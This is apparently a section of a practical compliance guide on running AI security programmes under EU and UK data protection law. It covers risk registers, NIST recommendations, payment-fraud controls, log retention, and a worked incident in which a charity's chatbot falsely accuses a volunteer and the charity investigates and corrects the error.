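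The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* had said that national authorities would start enforcing Article 4 on August 3, 2026. Guidance written before the amendment may still describe the stricter duty. The new version also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

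*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, recommends basic training for everyone, followed by more advanced and role-specific stages. According to the guidance, organisations do not need certificates, a standard course or an AI officer. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed, and advises organisations to record the content and length of each measure and who took part. A list of participants may satisfy a regulator, but only the results of the role tests and document checks can show whether the training needs to change, so the organisation should keep those results with the list.

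## Running a security programme and responding to incidents

Safeguards and training can stop working when circumstances change, such as when a supplier replaces the model or an employee switches on web search. A filter can also fail without anyone noticing. A security programme is a routine for catching these changes and failures and dealing with any harm that occurs. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* that organisations must comply with data protection law and be able to demonstrate that they do, so each step of the programme should leave a record.

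| Step | Record that proves it | Common failure | Duty or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| List systems and data | An inventory of models, versions and the data each can reach | It leaves out AI features inside ordinary office software | Advice, but the GDPR makes most organisations keep a record of how they process personal data |
| Name an owner | A page naming one person who can switch the system off | A committee owns it, and nobody can act on a Saturday | Advice |
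| Assess risk | A dated impact assessment and a risk register | Staff write the assessment after the launch | Duty if the risk to people is likely to be high |
| Set limits on use | A list of permitted uses and the settings that enforce it | The software still allows what the policy forbids | Duty for automated decisions and access to personal data, otherwise advice |
| Test before release | Saved questions, answers and scores, with pass marks set beforehand | The team lowers the pass mark after seeing the results | Mostly advice, but the GDPR requires regular tests of security measures |
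| Monitor | Dated samples of real answers, and a list of complaints | Nobody retests after the supplier changes the model | Mostly advice |
| Respond | An incident log with times and decisions | Someone fixes the fault and destroys the evidence | Duty for personal data breaches |
| Review | A list of changes, each with a deadline and proof of completion | The lessons stay in the report | Advice |

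Nobody has counted how common each failure is, so the third column rests on judgement.

### What NIST recommends

NIST's 2024 guide to generative AI, AI 600-1, suggests just over 200 voluntary actions. NIST notes that not every action suits every organisation. A small organisation could start with those on personal data and false content.

NIST suggests that the inventory include each system's underlying model and version, its known faults, any sensitive data it handles and who oversees it. An organisation can exempt AI features embedded in other software if its policy defines the exemption. Exempting them is risky for privacy, because an assistant inside an email program may be able to read every message about a customer.

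NIST recommends setting minimum scores that a system must meet before release. Testers should attack the system to see whether it reveals personal information or users' locations. They should also compare its answers with known facts and check its citations, both before and after release. NIST warns against relying on "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", such as a manager approving a chatbot after asking it three questions.

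NIST advises organisations to decide in advance what would make them switch a system off, and to record near misses as well as actual harm. It also suggests measuring how many recommendations from security checks and incidents the organisation carries out. This is a good test of the review step, because recommendations such as "improve monitoring" are easy to write without acting on them.

The guide supplements NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which NIST is now revising. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the framework. An organisation should note which edition its policy follows, since later editions may cover false content less.

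### Impact assessments

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written study of how a planned use of personal data could harm people. Article 35 of the GDPR, which the ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA* quotes, requires one before the processing starts if it is likely to create a high risk. RPC's *ICO updates its guidance on AI and data protection*, a law firm's summary, lists uses of AI that meet this condition. They include:

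- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas, with internet forums as an example.

A company that had a model search thousands of forum accounts for signs of illness would meet at least the last two.

The assessment describes the processing and its purpose, explains why the processing is necessary, and sets out the risks and how the organisation will reduce them. Some risk may remain, but if it is high, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts the processing, according to *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, an official guide for businesses in Northern Ireland.

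The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Fieldfisher's *AI privacy compliance getting data protection impact assessments right* notes that suppliers who only process data for a controller have to help but need not do the assessment themselves. An employer that rents a recruitment chatbot therefore remains responsible, even if the supplier provides a ready-made document.

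The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has written a standard form, *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). Organisations use it to record the controllers, the suppliers, the personal data, the purposes and any secondary uses. The EDPB recommends the form but does not require it. Public comments closed on June 9, 2026, and the EDPB (2026) plans for national authorities to adopt the final version or make their own forms compatible with it.

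An assessment form that lists the data a system processes can miss what the model infers. A support chatbot that never asks about health may still receive enough clues to infer a user's illness. The assessment should therefore include the results of an inference test as well as a list of the fields that users fill in.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Adding a person at the end of the process may not avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender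 relies heavily on it. A model's profile of a job applicant could also count as one if an employer relies heavily on it.

The UK has moved to a more permissive rule. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* describes Article 22 as repealed in the UK and replaced by Articles 22A to 22D. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) allows most solely automated decisions with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which could include an inferred illness. In January 2026 the official text still marked the new articles as not fully in force, so which rule applies depends on the date of the decision.

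Under the UK text, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Lewis Silkin advises that reviewers need the knowledge, authority and time to depart from a system's recommendation. An employer can check whether reviewers do depart from it by recording how often they overrule the model. It can also occasionally give them an invented applicant whose summary contains a planted error, and a reviewer who approves all of these is not providing much oversight.

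### Controls that do not depend on spotting a fake

As AI-written messages improve, an organisation should assume that some will fool its staff. Several controls still work when that happens.

Staff can confirm every payment to a new account and every change of bank details by calling a number already on file, never one given in the request. The FBI recommends this, but there appears to be no randomised trial of it for payments. The evidence for confirming through a second channel is better for logins. In 2019 Google reported that a confirmation prompt on the user's phone stopped 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 90% of targeted ones.

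When staff check a payment request or a change of bank details through a second channel, the organisation must choose that channel itself. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected that an email about a secret transaction was phishing. A video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues reassured the employee, who paid out about $25 million. The fraudsters had arranged the call. Phoning the finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. For a firm that changes 40 suppliers' bank details a month, a five-minute call for each would take 3 hours 20 minutes. The rule must also cover urgent requests from the chief executive, which fraudsters are most likely to imitate.

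Least access means giving each person and system only the personal data needed for the task. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours does not need access to personnel files, and without access it cannot leak them. The GDPR requires organisations to limit access to personal data, but choosing the settings takes judgement. The benefit follows from how the control works, so no behavioural experiment is needed to show it, but someone should test the settings by requesting forbidden files from an ordinary account. Least access does not stop a chatbot from making up information.

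The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to publish less information that attackers could use. The evidence for this is mixed, since the AI-personalised emails in the German university trial worked least well on staff with the longest public profiles. Replacing individual addresses with a shared mailbox seems more promising, but no trial has removed staff details at random and measured the effect.

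Finally, an organisation can prepare for corrections in advance by drafting the wording, deciding who approves it and listing contacts at the main chatbot and search companies. Full Fact saw some chatbot answers improve once its fact checks were available to cite, which gives some support to publishing corrections quickly. Whether a prepared draft leads to better corrections is still a matter of expert judgement.

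### A register of three risks

A risk register lists what could go wrong, how likely it is, how much harm it would do and what the organisation is doing about it. Many organisations score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The example below is for an invented European charity with a chatbot on its website.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Score if each rating could be one point off |
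|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee pays a false invoice | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 to 20 |
| The chatbot accuses a named person of a crime | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 to 15 |
| The chatbot gives the wrong date for an event | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 to 15 |

Small changes in the ratings could reverse this ranking. Multiplying the ratings also distorts their meaning. Suppose the likelihood ratings of 2, 3 and 4 mean once in ten years, once a year and once a month, and the impact ratings of 2, 4 and 5 mean losses of €500, €20,000 and €500,000. The expected loss per year is then €20,000 for the invoice, €50,000 for the accusation and €6,000 for the wrong date. The accusation becomes the largest risk because an impact of 5 is 25 times as bad as a 4, but adds only a quarter to the score.

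The amounts in euros are also less exact than they look. Suppose the charity rated the accusation as a once-in-ten-years event because it saw none in 200 test questions about people. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the public asks 2,000 such questions a year, the chatbot could make anywhere from zero to about 30 false accusations a year. Averaging five managers' guesses to get a score of 10.4 would hide this uncertainty without reducing it.

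The loss in euros also covers only harm to the charity, whereas a DPIA has to consider harm to the person accused. NIST recommends that organisations document the risks they cannot measure and explain why. The charity could replace the score with a range and the evidence for it, and give priority to any risk that could ruin someone's life. Each entry also needs an owner, a control and the date of the last test.

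### One incident from start to finish

At 9:10 on a Monday, a parent sends the charity a screenshot. The parent had asked the chatbot who runs the Tuesday reading club. It named a volunteer, Maria Lind, and added that she had a conviction for fraud from 2019. She has no convictions. (She and the other details are invented.)

The operations manager, who is responsible for the chatbot, saves the evidence before anyone changes a setting. The evidence includes the screenshot, the full conversation, the time, the model version, the chatbot's instructions, the search setting and copies of the pages it retrieved. The manager also exempts these records from automatic deletion. Only three people can open the folder that holds them, because they contain the accusation.

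The manager then asks the live chatbot the parent's question five times, and two of the answers contain the accusation. That is enough to act on, and further tests can wait until a private copy of the system is available. By 9:40 the manager has switched off web search and all answers about people. A search of the logs finds the accusation in seven conversations over the past 12 days. Three of the users, including the parent, left an email address.

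On the private copy, the accusation appears in 21 of 50 runs with web search on and in none of 50 with it off. It comes from the retrieved pages, one of which is a newspaper report about the fraud conviction of another Maria Lind, who is 61 and lives in a different city.

The manager phones Maria that morning so she does not hear about it from a parent first. The manager tells her exactly what the chatbot said, how many conversations included it and what the charity has switched off, and gives her a direct number. The charity does not ask her to prove her innocence. Suspending her as a precaution would treat the chatbot's statement as evidence and make other volunteers wonder what she had done.

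Under the GDPR, Maria has a right to correction, and the charity must tell recipients about the correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The charity adapts its prepared text and agrees the wording with her. It then writes to the three users it can reach, explaining that the chatbot confused her with someone else and that she has no conviction. The charity cannot identify the other four. A notice on its home page might reach them, but it would also tell thousands of visitors about an accusation that seven people had seen, so the charity publishes one only if Maria wants it.

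The charity must also decide whether to notify the data protection authority. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Here the chatbot mixed up two people, but there was no breach of security. The charity may have broken the GDPR's accuracy principle, but it probably does not have to report a breach.

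The answer would be different if the chatbot had disclosed a real conviction from a confidential file. Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, would then require the charity to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, which here means by Thursday morning. Notification isn't required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The charity would probably also have to inform Maria under Article 34, and EdLaw's *Security of processing and breach notification* shows that the authority can order the charity to tell her if it hasn't. If the supplier discovered the breach, it would have to tell the charity without undue delay.

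ISW Legal's *Chapter 4 · Controller and Processor* advises documenting every breach, including those the organisation decides not to report. The charity documents this borderline case and its reasons.

The Digital Omnibus may change these deadlines, though the 72-hour limit still applied in October 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a Commission proposal to allow 96 hours and to focus notification on higher-risk breaches. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that member states want each country to have a single entry point for incident reports.

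The newspaper report explains the chatbot's error but not how that error reached the public. Twelve days before the complaint, an employee had switched on web search so the chatbot could answer questions about bus times, and nobody had rerun the tests. Although the charity cannot stop its supplier's model from confusing people with the same name, it can require a test after every settings change.

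The charity restricts the chatbot to its own website and adds a check that stops accusations of crime. It then runs 300 tests on the private copy. These use the parent's question, reworded and leading questions, misspelled names, and the names of other volunteers who share a name with someone else. None produces an accusation, which suggests a rate below about 1% for questions like these. The testers also confirm that the chatbot can still tell parents who runs the reading club. The manager reopens the chatbot on Friday, tells Maria and schedules another test in a month.

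NIST suggests a minimum set of fields for incident records, including the system, the reporter, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. The charity also needs to record the exact question, the model version, the retrieved pages and its decision about notification. Without these, a new manager could not repeat the test or explain the decision to a regulator.

### How long to keep logs

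The charity could trace the seven conversations because it keeps full logs for 30 days. With a seven-day limit, it would have lost the conversations from the first five days. But the logs also contain parents' questions about learning difficulties, debts and divorce. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, but does not specify a number of days.

The longer a company keeps conversations, the more an intruder or a curious employee can read, and a court can order the company to keep them longer than it planned. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order stopped applying to new conversations in September.

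Removing names from the logs offers limited protection, because a model can often identify the writer from other details. Keeping different records for different periods is safer.

| Record | How long the charity keeps it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 30 days | To trace who saw a harmful answer |
| Conversations saved for an incident | Until the case and any legal deadline have ended | To answer the person harmed, a regulator or a court |
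| Tests that use invented people | Five years | To compare model versions without storing users' data |
| Monthly counts of errors and complaints | Five years | To show trends |

These periods are examples, and an organisation can set its own by checking how long people usually take to complain. If nine out of ten complaints arrive within three weeks, keeping conversations for 30 days will cover most of them. When someone complains later, the organisation can still put the same question to the old model version if it is available, but it will not know who else saw the answer.

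The charity should also limit who can open the logs, record each time someone does, and tell users the retention period before they start typing. Maria can ask for a copy of the data about her, including the seven conversations. Before sending them, the charity has to remove any details that would identify the parents, not just their names.
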